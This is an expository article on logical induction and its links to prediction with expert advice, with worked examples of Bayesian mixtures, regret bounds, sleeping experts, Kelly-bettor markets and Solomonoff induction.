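# Logical induction and its relation to prediction with expert advice

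## Uncertainty about mathematical facts

Logical induction is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and revises those probabilities day by day as proofs come in. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Logical Induction* (2016). It is closely related to prediction with expert advice, a part of learning theory in which a program combines the forecasts of many "experts" and gives more weight to those with better records. *Logical Induction* presents the algorithm as theory and calls it "ultimately impractical" as a tool.

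Matrix multiplication provides a recent example of such a question. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the schoolbook way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes on the order of n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 refinements had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent cannot be less than 2, because any method has to produce all n² entries of the product. Many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it is 9/4, with the exponent formalized in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

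A careful person assigning a probability in 2021 to the claim that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2 would have found evidence on both sides. Upper bounds on the exponent had been falling for half a century, and the known lower bounds gave no sign that it had to be above 2. Markus Bläser had shown that any method needs at least about 2.5n² multiplications, but the constant factor doesn't affect the exponent. On the other hand, progress on the upper bound had nearly stopped around 2.37. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributed the experts' opinions to "a sense of how the world should be".

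In early October 2026, OpenAI released an argument that lowered the upper bound on the exponent to 9/4 over the complex numbers, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam showed that no argument of that kind could go lower. Another kind of argument might still have reached 2, but a sensible person would presumably have moved some belief from 2 towards 9/4, though it is hard to say how much.

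### A coin and a digit of pi

Probability theory has exact rules for learning from evidence, but they do not help with uncertainty about mathematical facts. To show why, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer whose program the observer knows completely. The observer might be unsure of the output because the input came from an unseen coin toss, in which case someone has to look at the coin. Or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and the observer, who has not done the calculation, could work out the answer without new evidence.

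A reasoner has logical uncertainty about a statement when known axioms or a known program already determine whether it is true, but the reasoner has not had time to work out the answer. Doubt about the digit is one example, and doubt about the exponent of matrix multiplication is another. The exponent has a fixed value, so if it is 9/4 today, it was also 9/4 in 1969.

Probability theory deals well with the coin. It has no room for doubt about the digit, and the reason is a rule that looks harmless: if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). The rule holds because B can be true either along with A or without it, so that

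P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A),

and the last term is never negative. Now let B be the statement "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose that B is true. A finite calculation proves it, so B follows from the axioms of arithmetic with no further help. A statement that follows from the axioms alone also follows from the axioms plus anything else, and in particular 1+1=2 implies B. The rule then gives P(1+1=2) ≤ P(B). Anyone who is certain that 1+1=2 has to be just as certain of the digit. If the digit is something other than 7, the same steps applied to "not B" force P(B) down to 0.

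As with claims about digits, every theorem must get probability 1 and every refutable statement probability 0. In 2021, the only permissible probability for "the exponent is 2" was therefore 0, even though many of the best-informed people in the field believed it. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, because the reasoner must already be certain of every consequence of what it accepts. Garriga Alonso (2018), in the Cambridge talk *Logical Induction*, pointed out that no program that finishes in finite time can meet the requirement in general. No algorithm can tell, for every statement of arithmetic, whether a proof of it exists.

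One repair is to apply the rule only after somebody has proved that A implies B. Ian Hacking proposed a version of this in 1967, and Paul Christiano proposed another in 2014. This repair removes the absurdity but does not determine what the probability should be before the proof, which is the only question in the matrix case.

### The Dutch book argument

The classic reason for keeping these laws of probability is an argument about betting, which Frank Ramsey gave in 1931 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937. It treats a probability as a price, so someone who gives a statement probability p should be willing to buy or sell, for p dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. If a bettor gives 60% to rain tomorrow and also 60% to no rain, a bookmaker can sell the bettor both tickets for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so the bettor loses 20 cents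 whatever the weather. A set of bets with a guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book, and prices are safe from every Dutch book exactly when they obey the laws of probability.

The same test applies to the digits of pi. A bettor who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit prices a ticket that pays $1 if it is a 7 at 10 cents, which seems sensible. A bookmaker who has calculated it buys the ticket if the digit is a 7, for a profit of 90 cents, and otherwise sells it and keeps the 10 cents. The bookmaker takes no risk, because the digit could not have been different. This is a Dutch book by de Finetti's definition, so complete safety from Dutch books also requires logical omniscience. Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that the standard is implausibly strong, since the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the bettor lacks.

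The rain bettor seems more at fault than the pi bettor, though. The rain bettor could have found the mistake by adding two numbers, while the pi bettor would have had to carry out a calculation that no one could finish for a digit far enough out. Hacking and Eells both wanted a weaker test that would account for this difference. Garrabrant and colleagues built their method on such a test, which requires, roughly, that no efficiently computable betting strategy should make unlimited profits at limited risk.

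### Good, Savage, Hacking and Gaifman

The problem was recognized long before 2016. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this recognition back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1950 proposed a relaxed set of constraints for reasoners with limited time. Good also wanted the method to be computable, a requirement that some later proposals don't meet.

In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that would account for the effort of thinking. The requirement that a reasoner with no better information assign probability 1/10 to each possible value of a distant digit of pi also dates back at least to Savage. Also in 1967, Hacking looked for approximate versions of the probability laws and of the Dutch book test. Eells later found flaws in Hacking's methods, and "Logical Induction" (2016) calls them "ultimately unsatisfactory" but describes its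 own approach as close to Hacking's in spirit.

In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman described what probabilities should look like for a reasoner with unlimited time. Later work uses his description as its definition of coherence. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) states this definition in terms of completions. A completion of a set of axioms marks every statement in the language true or false without contradicting the axioms or itself. Probabilities are coherent if they come from spreading a total weight of 1 over the completions, so that the probability of a statement is the combined weight of the completions in which it is true.

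For example, suppose the axioms prove that A implies B but settle neither A nor B. Three combinations remain: both true, only B true, and neither true. If their weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, then P(A) is 0.2 and P(B) is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. No choice of weights can make A more likely than B, because B is true in every completion where A is true. Theorems have probability 1 because they are true in every completion. Coherent probabilities therefore obey the laws of probability and respect all logical relations between statements. A reasoner with limited time cannot achieve this, but coherence can still be a target that its probabilities approach as the days pass.

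### Proofs that arrive over time

Making "before the proof" precise requires a fixed notion of proof and a way to measure time. A formal theory provides the notion of proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe counting, addition and multiplication of whole numbers. They also include the principle that any property that holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, holds for every whole number. A proof is a finite text in which each step is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a mechanical rule, so a program can check it. The language of Peano arithmetic can also express statements about computations, such as "this program, given the input 7, outputs 0", even if running the program would take a century.

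Garrabrant and colleagues mark time with a deductive process, a computable procedure that adds proved statements to a finite list day by day and never removes any. In their standard example, the list for day n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. They also suggest picturing a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database.

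The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is now a very large real example of this. The hypothesis is a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, and was one of the unproved statements that opened the 2016 paper. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof written as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof in the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of them had compiled the code and several independent checkers had passed it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, welcomed the event in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) and predicted an "arduous" road to human understanding of the proof. A deductive process lists proved statements whether or not anyone understands the proofs. In the standard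 example, even at one character a line, a proof as long as Alpöge's would not count until day 17 million.

The twin prime conjecture, the other one mentioned in the paper's opening lines, holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. It was still open in September 2026. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other, and Garrabrant et al. (2016) admit that they were tempted to raise their confidence in the conjecture. By 2014 other mathematicians had cut the gap to 246. The statistician Weijie Su, working with an AI model, later cut it to 186. He told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the conjecture itself remained far off because the method behind all these records runs into a structural obstacle before it reaches 2. So the fall from 246 to 186 probably deserves very little weight as evidence for the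 conjecture, much less than Zhang's result did. A good method for assigning confidence would have to distinguish between the two results, even though they are theorems of the same form.

It would also have to work faster than the list grows. A calculation is usually considered feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps on day n stays below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. On day 100, n³ is a million steps. A search through all strings of 100 binary symbols takes 2^100 steps, which is more than 10^30, and brute-force search for proofs also grows exponentially. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence efficiently computable if a program can produce its nth member in polynomial time. They chose this limit for mathematical convenience and say that a stricter one, such as n², would also work and give a faster but less capable reasoner.

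Facts that take a lot of computation to check can follow patterns that are easy to spot. Checking whether "1+1+1+1+1+1+1+1+1+1+1 is even" is true takes a moment's counting even for someone who knows the rule, and a reasoner who has noticed the rule can fill in thousands of such answers. Similarly, if a slow program only ever outputs 0 or 1, anyone who notices this can rule out a 5 without waiting for the program to finish. To separate what a reasoner has already worked out from what it could still work out, the framework has the reasoner write down its beliefs each day as a finite list of statements with a probability for each. The reasoner's task is to give high probabilities to statements that the deductive process will later prove and low probabilities to statements that it will refute, well before the process reaches them.

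### What to ask of the probabilities

Coherence in the long run is too weak a demand by itself. A reasoner could give 100% to "the program outputs 0" and also 100% to "the program outputs 1", right up to the day the program halts, then correct both figures and be perfectly coherent ever after. There was no agreed definition of success for the earlier days, so people in the field drew up lists of things that a good reasoner ought to do. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen of these desiderata. Their method meets twelve:

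- A program can compute the probabilities.
- In the limit of unlimited time, the probabilities are coherent.
- They are roughly coherent along the way, so that two statements the reasoner knows to be incompatible get probabilities that add up to no more than 1, even while both are undecided.
- Where the reasoner has nothing better to go on, a statement gets the rate at which similar statements are true.
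- Of the statements that get 30%, about 30% turn out to be true.
- No statement stays stuck at 0 or 1 without a disproof or a proof.
- Any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list gets a probability above 0 as a whole, even if the axioms are infinite in number.
- Given enough time, the reasoner predicts sequences of data at least as well as Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor from the 1960s, up to a constant.
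- Conditional probabilities approximately follow Bayes' theorem.
- A reasoner that knows something also knows that it knows it.
- The reasoner expects its future probabilities to be more accurate than its present ones.
- Nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice.

The method clearly misses three of the remaining five. It does not run efficiently, it does not focus on the statements that matter for a decision, and it does not become certain of a general law as confirming instances accumulate (no method can do that and also satisfy the first two items above). "Logical Induction" leaves the other two open: whether the method gives sensible answers to questions with impossible premises, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, and whether it gives a new theory credit for explaining old evidence.

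"Logical Induction" describes a method designed to satisfy only the first and last of the twelve items on the list. The other ten follow from those two, which the paper presents as a sign that the method captures part of good reasoning about mathematics, much as the Dutch book argument supports ordinary probability. The paper also acknowledges that several of the twelve hold only in the limit, or with errors that shrink slowly, which is a serious limitation for someone who wanted a number for the matrix exponent in 2021.

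The item about "similar statements" is hard to apply to the exponent because, unlike with the digits of pi, it is not obvious which statements are similar. One person might look at how often the tidy answer that experts expect turns out to be right, and another at how often a bound that has stalled for decades is already near the truth. These two forecasting rules would have given quite different numbers in 2021, but they can at least be compared by their records on questions that mathematicians have since settled.

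## Combining a fixed set of forecasters

The two rules for guessing the matrix exponent are both forecasters, meaning they state a probability for each coming outcome. The goal of prediction with expert advice is to do nearly as well as the best forecaster in a fixed set, without knowing beforehand which one that will be. David Blackwell and James Hannan worked on early versions of the problem in the 1950s. Nick Littlestone, Manfred Warmuth, Vladimir Vovk and others gave it its present form around 1990. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) is a book-length account of the theory.

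In the simplest case, the forecasters answer only yes or no and one of them never makes a mistake. Each day, the combined method goes with the majority of the forecasters that have been right every time so far. Whenever this majority is wrong, the method drops at least half of the remaining forecasters. With 1,000 forecasters, it can make at most nine mistakes, however many days it runs. If every forecaster sometimes errs, dropping one after a single mistake is too harsh, and the method should lower the forecaster's weight instead.

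### The Bayesian mixture

Lowering weights sensibly requires a way to score probabilities. The log loss of a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecaster that gave the actual outcome probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Giving it probability 0 makes the loss infinite. A forecaster's total log loss over many rounds is minus the natural logarithm of the product of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes.

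For N forecasters, the procedure is as follows:

1. Give every forecaster the weight 1/N.
2. Announce the weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities.
3. When the outcome arrives, multiply each weight by the probability that its forecaster gave to that outcome.
4. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1, and go back to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 are Bayes' rule, with each weight treated as the probability that its forecaster is the correct one. The combined forecast is therefore called a Bayesian mixture, although the procedure works equally well if none of the forecasters is correct.

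Suppose that three forecasters always give "yes" a probability of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively, and that the outcomes are yes, yes, no.

| Round | Weights of the 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 forecasters | Mixture's probability of yes | Outcome | Mixture's log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0.533 | yes | 0.63 |
| 2 | 56.3%, 31.3%, 12.5% | 0.688 | yes | 0.37 |
| 3 | 73.6%, 22.7%, 3.6% | 0.784 | no | 1.53 |

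The mixture loses 2.53 in total. The 0.9 forecaster loses 2.51, the 0.5 forecaster 2.08 and the 0.2 forecaster 3.44. Regret is the combined forecast's total loss minus the total loss of the best forecaster in the set, which is 0.45 here. Two early successes had moved most of the weight to the 0.9 forecaster, which increased the mixture's loss in round 3. After that round, the 0.5 forecaster has the most weight, at 53%.

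### Why regret is at most ln N

Let P₁ be the product of the probabilities that forecaster 1 gave to the actual outcomes over all T rounds, and define P₂ to P_N in the same way. If one skips step 4, forecaster i ends with the weight P_i/N. The weights then no longer add up to 1, so the mixture has to divide by their total when it takes the average. This means that the probability it gives to each actual outcome is the total weight after the round divided by the total weight before it. When one multiplies these fractions together for all the rounds, everything cancels except the last total:

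P_mix = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N)/N ≥ P_best/N.

Taking minus the logarithm of both ends gives

L_mix ≤ L_best + ln N,

where L stands for total log loss. In the example the three products are 0.081, 0.125 and 0.032. Their average is 0.0793, and minus its logarithm is 2.53, as in the table. The limit on regret was ln 3, or 1.10.

The bound does not depend on the number of rounds, so a mixture of a million forecasters loses at most 13.8 more than the best of them, however long it runs. Forecasters that deserve more trust at the start can be given larger initial weights, and the regret against a forecaster with initial weight w is then at most ln(1/w). This version also works for an infinite list of forecasters, as long as the weights add up to 1.

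However, under log loss the Bayesian mixture can never beat the best forecaster in its set, because the probability it assigns to the observed sequence is a weighted average of the probabilities the forecasters assign, and an average is never larger than its largest member.

No other method can guarantee a regret below ln N for every set of N forecasters. Suppose there are eight forecasters, each certain of a different sequence of three yes-or-no outcomes. Any method must give at least one of the eight sequences a probability of 1/8 or less. If that sequence occurs, the method loses at least ln 8, while one of the forecasters loses nothing. For a particular set of forecasters, a lower guarantee may be possible. With the three forecasters in the table and three rounds, the mixture's regret is at most 0.93, which it reaches after three yeses. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe a method that would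 guarantee at most 0.69 here, by giving each whole sequence a probability proportional to the highest probability any forecaster gives it. But this method requires the number of rounds to be fixed in advance, and it generally involves sums over exponentially many sequences.

The proof assumes nothing about where the outcomes come from. They may be random, follow a fixed rule, or come from an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) also makes no assumptions about the source of the outcomes. The guarantee therefore suits mathematics, where the answers are not random. But it is only relative to the forecasters being combined, so a mixture of bad forecasters will be bad.

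The procedure requires prompt feedback because step 3 needs the outcome of each round before the next forecast. A 1969 forecast about the matrix exponent would have had no score until 2026.

### Other losses

Under log loss, a forecaster that gives probability 0 to something that happens has weight 0 from then on, however good its later forecasts are. Absolute loss and squared loss limit the penalty for such a mistake. If y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the absolute loss of a forecast p is |p − y| and the squared loss is (p − y)², and neither can exceed 1 in a round. But absolute loss rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes that yes has a probability of 0.6 expects to lose 0.48 by forecasting 0.6 and only 0.40 by forecasting 1.

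The usual method for bounded losses is exponential weights. It gives a forecaster with total loss L a weight proportional to e^(−ηL), where η is a positive number that sets how fast the weights react. Under log loss with η = 1, this weight is the product of the forecaster's past probabilities, so the method is the Bayesian mixture again. For a loss between 0 and 1 that is convex in the forecast (the loss of an average is never more than the average loss), Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that

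regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The proof again tracks the total weight. The total is at least the best forecaster's weight, so its logarithm falls by at most ηL_best + ln N over all the rounds. In each round it falls by at least η times the combined forecast's loss, minus η²/8. Adding up the rounds and dividing by η gives the bound. Lowering η increases the first term, because weight shifts to the best forecaster more slowly, but reduces the second, because luck changes the weights less. The bound is smallest when η = √(8 ln N/T), which makes regret at most √((T/2) ln N).

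With ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds, this limit is about 34, or 0.034 a round. After 100,000 rounds it is about 339, but only 0.0034 a round. If T is unknown, η can shrink over time, which roughly doubles the limit.

This is much worse than ln 10 ≈ 2.3, but no method can do better in general for absolute loss. Suppose fair coin tosses decide the outcomes and the forecasters guess at random. Any method then has an expected loss of T/2. When N and T are large, the luckiest of the N forecasters will lose about √((T/2) ln N) less than that, and no method can identify that forecaster in advance.

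All of this depends on being able to hedge. Suppose one forecaster always says yes, another always says no, and a method must itself answer yes or no. An opponent can make every one of the method's answers wrong, while one of the two forecasters is right at least half the time. Copying whichever forecaster has the best record can fail in the same way, because the leader may change just before each forecast. Ortner (2022), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction*, points out that copying the leader keeps regret below a constant when each forecaster's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Exponential weights perform somewhat worse in such easy cases but give protection in the hard ones.

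For squared loss, Vovk's aggregating algorithm brings the limit back to a multiple of ln N. It keeps the exponential weights w_i but doesn't necessarily announce their average. Instead, it looks for a forecast p that satisfies

loss(p, y) ≤ −(1/η) ln Σ w_i e^(−η·loss(f_i, y))

for both possible outcomes y, where f_i is the forecast of forecaster i. The sum on the right is the fraction of the total weight that would remain after the outcome y. If the algorithm can find such a p in every round, the argument for log loss goes through with hardly a change, and regret is at most (ln N)/η.

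For squared loss, such a p always exists when η is 2. In the first round of the example, the condition allows a loss of at most 0.238 if the outcome is yes and 0.276 if it is no. The plain average of 0.533 would lose 0.284 on a no, which is too much, but the aggregating algorithm can predict 0.519, which meets both limits. The guarantee for plain averaging needs η to be at most 1/2, so its regret bound is 2 ln N, compared with (ln N)/2 for the aggregating algorithm. Under log loss the two methods coincide, and under absolute loss no value of η guarantees that such a p exists.

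### Forecasters that may abstain

So far every forecaster has had to answer every question. But a rule about stalled upper bounds doesn't apply to the digits of pi, so scoring it on them would be unfair. Freund, Schapire and colleagues, in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, allowed forecasters to abstain, or "sleep". One of their applications was sorting news articles by topic, with a forecaster for each of perhaps 100,000 words. Each forecaster makes a prediction only when its word appears in the article.

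Under log loss, the mixture averages over only the forecasters that are awake and updates only their weights, keeping their total weight unchanged. Suppose the 0.9 forecaster in the example is asleep in round 2. The other two have weights of 0.3125 and 0.125, so the combined forecast is 0.414. After a yes outcome, their weights become 0.377 and 0.060, which still add up to 0.4375, and the 0.9 forecaster's weight stays at 0.5625.

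The lecture slides *Sleeping Experts*, from Royal Holloway, treat a sleeping forecaster as following those that are awake. The sleeper adopts their combined forecast as its own, so it does not change the average, and Bayes' rule leaves its weight unchanged.

Total loss is no longer a fair way to pick the best forecaster, since there may be no forecaster that was awake in every round. Freund and colleagues therefore compare their method with fixed mixtures of forecasters. When the mixture is a single forecaster, their theorem guarantees that the method's loss over the rounds in which that forecaster was awake exceeds the forecaster's own loss by at most ln N. This holds for all N forecasters at once, so a specialist can improve the forecasts in its own field without being good at anything else.

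### Betting markets as mixtures

The Bayesian mixture also describes a betting market. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies bettors who follow the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. A bettor can follow this rule by dividing all their money between yes and no tickets in proportion to the probabilities they assign to each outcome. Each ticket pays $1 if it wins.

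Each of the three forecasters starts with $100. In the first round they bet $90, $50 and $20 on yes, a total of $160, and the remaining $140 on no. For the market to balance, it must sell equal numbers of yes and no tickets, and a pair of tickets must cost $1. The $300 therefore buys 300 pairs, and a yes ticket costs 160/300 of a dollar, or 53.3 cents, which is the mixture's first forecast. The outcome is yes, so the forecasters now hold $168.75, $93.75 and $37.50. These are 56.25%, 31.25% and 12.5% of the money, the same as the weights for round 2.

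Beygelzimer and colleagues prove this in general. The price is the average of the bettors' beliefs weighted by wealth, and after each outcome wealth changes hands according to Bayes' rule. The bound on regret follows because no bettor's share of the wealth can exceed 1. If a bettor starts with a share w and has a total log loss d lower than the price's, that share grows to we^d, so d is at most ln(1/w).

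In one simulation, 100 bettors started with equal wealth and bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.5. Each bettor's belief about that probability was drawn at random between 0 and 1 and never changed, yet the price closely followed the observed frequency of the event over 150 rounds. After 15 rounds of one run, the event had occurred 10 times, and the richest bettors were those with beliefs near 2/3.

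A cautious bettor might stake only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends, which is the same as following the full rule with a belief between their own and the market price. A bettor who stakes nothing in effect accepts the price, just as a sleeping forecaster adopts the combined forecast. Accepting the combined forecast would often be wise. For example, in an online contest called ProbabilitySports, the plain average of all the forecasts did better than 99.7% of the participants.

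These results depend on how people bet. The Kelly bettors in the model take the price as given and don't try to infer from it what other people know. If the better forecasters in a market don't follow the Kelly rule, a Kelly bettor with a worse record could collect most of the money, and the price would then move towards the worse forecasts.

### Mixtures of experts in neural networks

In machine learning, "mixture of experts" usually refers instead to a system that sets its experts' weights separately for each input. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained a system of several small neural networks, each of which learned to handle part of the training data. On a task of distinguishing vowels, the training procedure divided the work into subtasks that very simple networks could solve. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, by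 Nowlan and Hinton, describes the further network, called the gate, that sets the experts' weights based on the input.

Many large language models now contain layers of this kind. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a layer with 64 experts, where the gate scores all of them for each input but uses only the two with the highest scores. In the 1991 design, every expert usually contributed to every answer, so each answer required more computation as experts were added. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that using only a few experts lets a model grow without a matching increase in computation per input.

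Both kinds of mixture take weighted averages, but a neural gate computes the weights from the current input, using parameters learned jointly with the experts, while the Bayesian mixture computes them from the forecasters' records and needs no training. The ln N theorem applies to weights computed from those records, so it gives no guarantee for a neural mixture.

### Can the theorems justify induction?

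A guarantee that assumes nothing about the world appeals to philosophers who want to justify induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. David Hume argued that induction's past success cannot justify it, since that reasoning already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach tried to show that induction succeeds if any method does. His version of induction uses an event's observed frequency to estimate its long-run frequency. The estimate approaches the long-run frequency if there is one, and Reichenbach claimed that no method can succeed if there isn't.

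The last claim is wrong. A counterexample is the sequence of one yes, two noes, four yeses, eight noes, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. The proportion of yeses never converges, but anyone who spots the pattern can predict every outcome.

Gerhard Schurz has developed a more careful argument since 2008, using the theorems about expert advice. He applies induction to methods of prediction instead of to events, and calls this meta-induction. Combining methods according to their records is provably almost as good as using the best of them, whatever the world is like. Ordinary scientific induction has the best observed record so far, so the combination currently favours it. Schurz reaches this conclusion without assuming that nature is uniform. According to Ortner, Schurz favours the exponential weights method.

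Sterkenburg concludes in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that this argument "goes a long way" but proves less than one might hope. One difficulty is that the guarantee has to cover the short run. If a method made absurd predictions for a thousand rounds and then switched to exponential weights, its average regret would still go to zero, so a guarantee about the long run alone would justify any prediction for tomorrow. The bounds on regret after a given number of rounds mostly solve this problem.

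A harder difficulty is that giving science more weight than any rival method does not guarantee following its predictions. If science has ten times the weight of each of 100 rivals, it has only 9% of the total, and the rivals together could outweigh it. Schurz therefore needs the strong empirical premise that science has predicted better than its rivals by a very wide margin. Sterkenburg leaves open whether this is true. Under log loss, such a margin may be easier to reach than it sounds, because if science gives the outcome twice the probability that a rival does in each of ten rounds, its weight relative to that rival grows by a factor of about 1,000. It is less clear how to score methods such as astrology, whose practitioners rarely state probabilities.

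Ortner raises a related worry that the theorems need forecasts that can be averaged, while many scientific questions have discrete answers. Schurz proposes using a group of forecasters whose answers are split in the right proportions. Sterkenburg considers this a less elegant way of stating a probability.

Even if the argument succeeds, Sterkenburg finds that it justifies following science only "for now", because a rival might start to predict better and the combination would then shift its weight to that rival. The theorems also give no guarantee relative to methods outside the pool. Since people keep inventing new methods of prediction, Sterkenburg argues that a full justification would need a guarantee that still holds as the pool grows.

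## Combining every computable forecaster

A guarantee can cover methods that people invent later if the pool contains every method from the start. Ray Solomonoff proposed something close to this in 1964, with a pool of every forecaster that a computer program can carry out.

The task is to predict a sequence of bits, one at a time. A hypothesis ν assigns each finite string x a probability ν(x) that the sequence begins with x. After seeing x, its probability that the next bit will be 1 is ν(x1)/ν(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Each hypothesis is therefore a forecaster in the earlier sense.

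### Weights from program length

An infinite pool cannot have equal weights that add up to 1. Solomonoff's approach gives a hypothesis ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. No program in the language used is the beginning of another, so a random sequence of bits can begin with at most one program. It begins with a given program of n bits with probability 2^(−n), so the weights add up to at most 1.

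The mixture gives the string x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses in the pool. No term is negative, so for every ν

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

One predictor dominates another if it gives every finite sequence at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the other gives it. The mixture dominates every hypothesis in its pool, and the fraction is 2^(−K(ν)). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

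L_M ≤ L_ν + K(ν) ln 2,

which is the finite mixture's bound for a forecaster with initial weight 2^(−K). A hypothesis with a 100-bit program starts with a weight of about 10^(−30), yet the mixture never loses more than 69.3 nats (units of log loss) beyond what that hypothesis loses, however long the sequence is.

If the hypothesis is a program that prints the whole sequence correctly, its own loss is zero. The mixture loses at least ln 2 whenever it gives the actual bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so with a 100-bit program this can happen at most 100 times. If a 1,000-bit program prints the binary digits of pi, the mixture makes at most 1,000 such mistakes over the whole infinite sequence. This guarantee is possible only because the definition puts no limit on computing time.

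A similar result holds for random data. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, gives Solomonoff's bound for a sequence drawn from a computable probability distribution μ. The expected sum of the squared differences between the mixture's forecasts and the true probabilities is at most (K(μ) ln 2)/2 plus a constant, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

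The lengths depend on the programming language. If a c-bit program can translate one language into another, switching between them raises the bound by at most c ln 2. This constant can matter a great deal for the first few thousand bits, though not in the long run.

### Why no program can compute the mixture

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam, arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal method of induction, showed that no computable forecaster can have the guarantee above. Given any program that assigns a probability to the next bit after every history, we can build a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down whichever bit it gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence is computable. The forecaster loses at least ln 2 on every bit, or 693 over 1,000 bits, while the hypothesis that prints this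 sequence loses nothing.

The mixture of all computable forecasters is therefore not a computable forecaster. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) considers this a refutation of the claim that Solomonoff found a universal method of prediction. If only computable methods count as methods people could use, then people could not use the mixture, even though it does as well as every computable method.

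Putnam's argument also shows that no program can list all the computable hypotheses, because a program with such a list could compute the mixture. The list would have to exclude programs that run forever on some histories without giving a probability, and no general test can identify them all. Solomonoff got around this by including these programs in the pool as well. Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous around 1970.

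A hypothesis that may stop giving answers is a semimeasure, which satisfies

ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x)

where an ordinary probability distribution would have equality. For example, a program might print 0110 and then run forever without printing anything else. It adds to the probability of 0110 but not to that of 01100 or 01101. The difference is the probability that the sequence simply ends.

Levin showed that a program can list all the semimeasures that can be approximated from below, meaning that a program can produce rising estimates that converge to each value. The mixture of all of these is the universal semimeasure M, which belongs to the same class. Up to a constant factor, M(x) is also the probability that a universal computer prints something beginning with x when its program comes from coin tosses. One can approximate this probability by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length)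 each time a program has printed x.

These estimates of M(x) only go up, but a forecast is a ratio of two of them and can rise or fall. Suppose the programs found so far give x0 a weight of 0.02 and x1 a weight of 0.01, so that 0 looks twice as likely as 1. If a five-bit program then finishes printing x1, it adds 1/32 to the weight of x1, and 1 becomes about twice as likely as 0. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, show that the forecasts can be computed only in the limit. A program's estimates converge to the correct forecast, but nobody can tell at any moment how far off they still are.

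*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two replies from defenders of Solomonoff's method conflict. Defenders often reply that the method can be approximated. To critics who say that the choice of programming language is arbitrary, they reply that the forecasts converge whichever language one chooses. But any approximation that a program can carry out is a computable forecaster, so by Putnam's argument there is a computable sequence on which it does not converge.

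### Rules that cover only some of the bits

The bound compares total losses over the whole sequence, so when only part of the sequence follows a rule, it does not guarantee good predictions on that part. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied sequences such as 00 11 11 00 11, in which every even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits are arbitrary. They note that any child would soon learn to predict the even bits. Many practical tasks have this form. In character recognition, a fairly simple rule connects each image to its label, but the order in which images arrive may follow no simple rule.

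The pool contains a hypothesis that treats each odd bit as a fair coin toss and each even bit as a copy of the bit before it. But this hypothesis loses 0.69 on every odd bit, so the mixture could match its total loss while predicting the odd bits slightly better and the even bits much worse.

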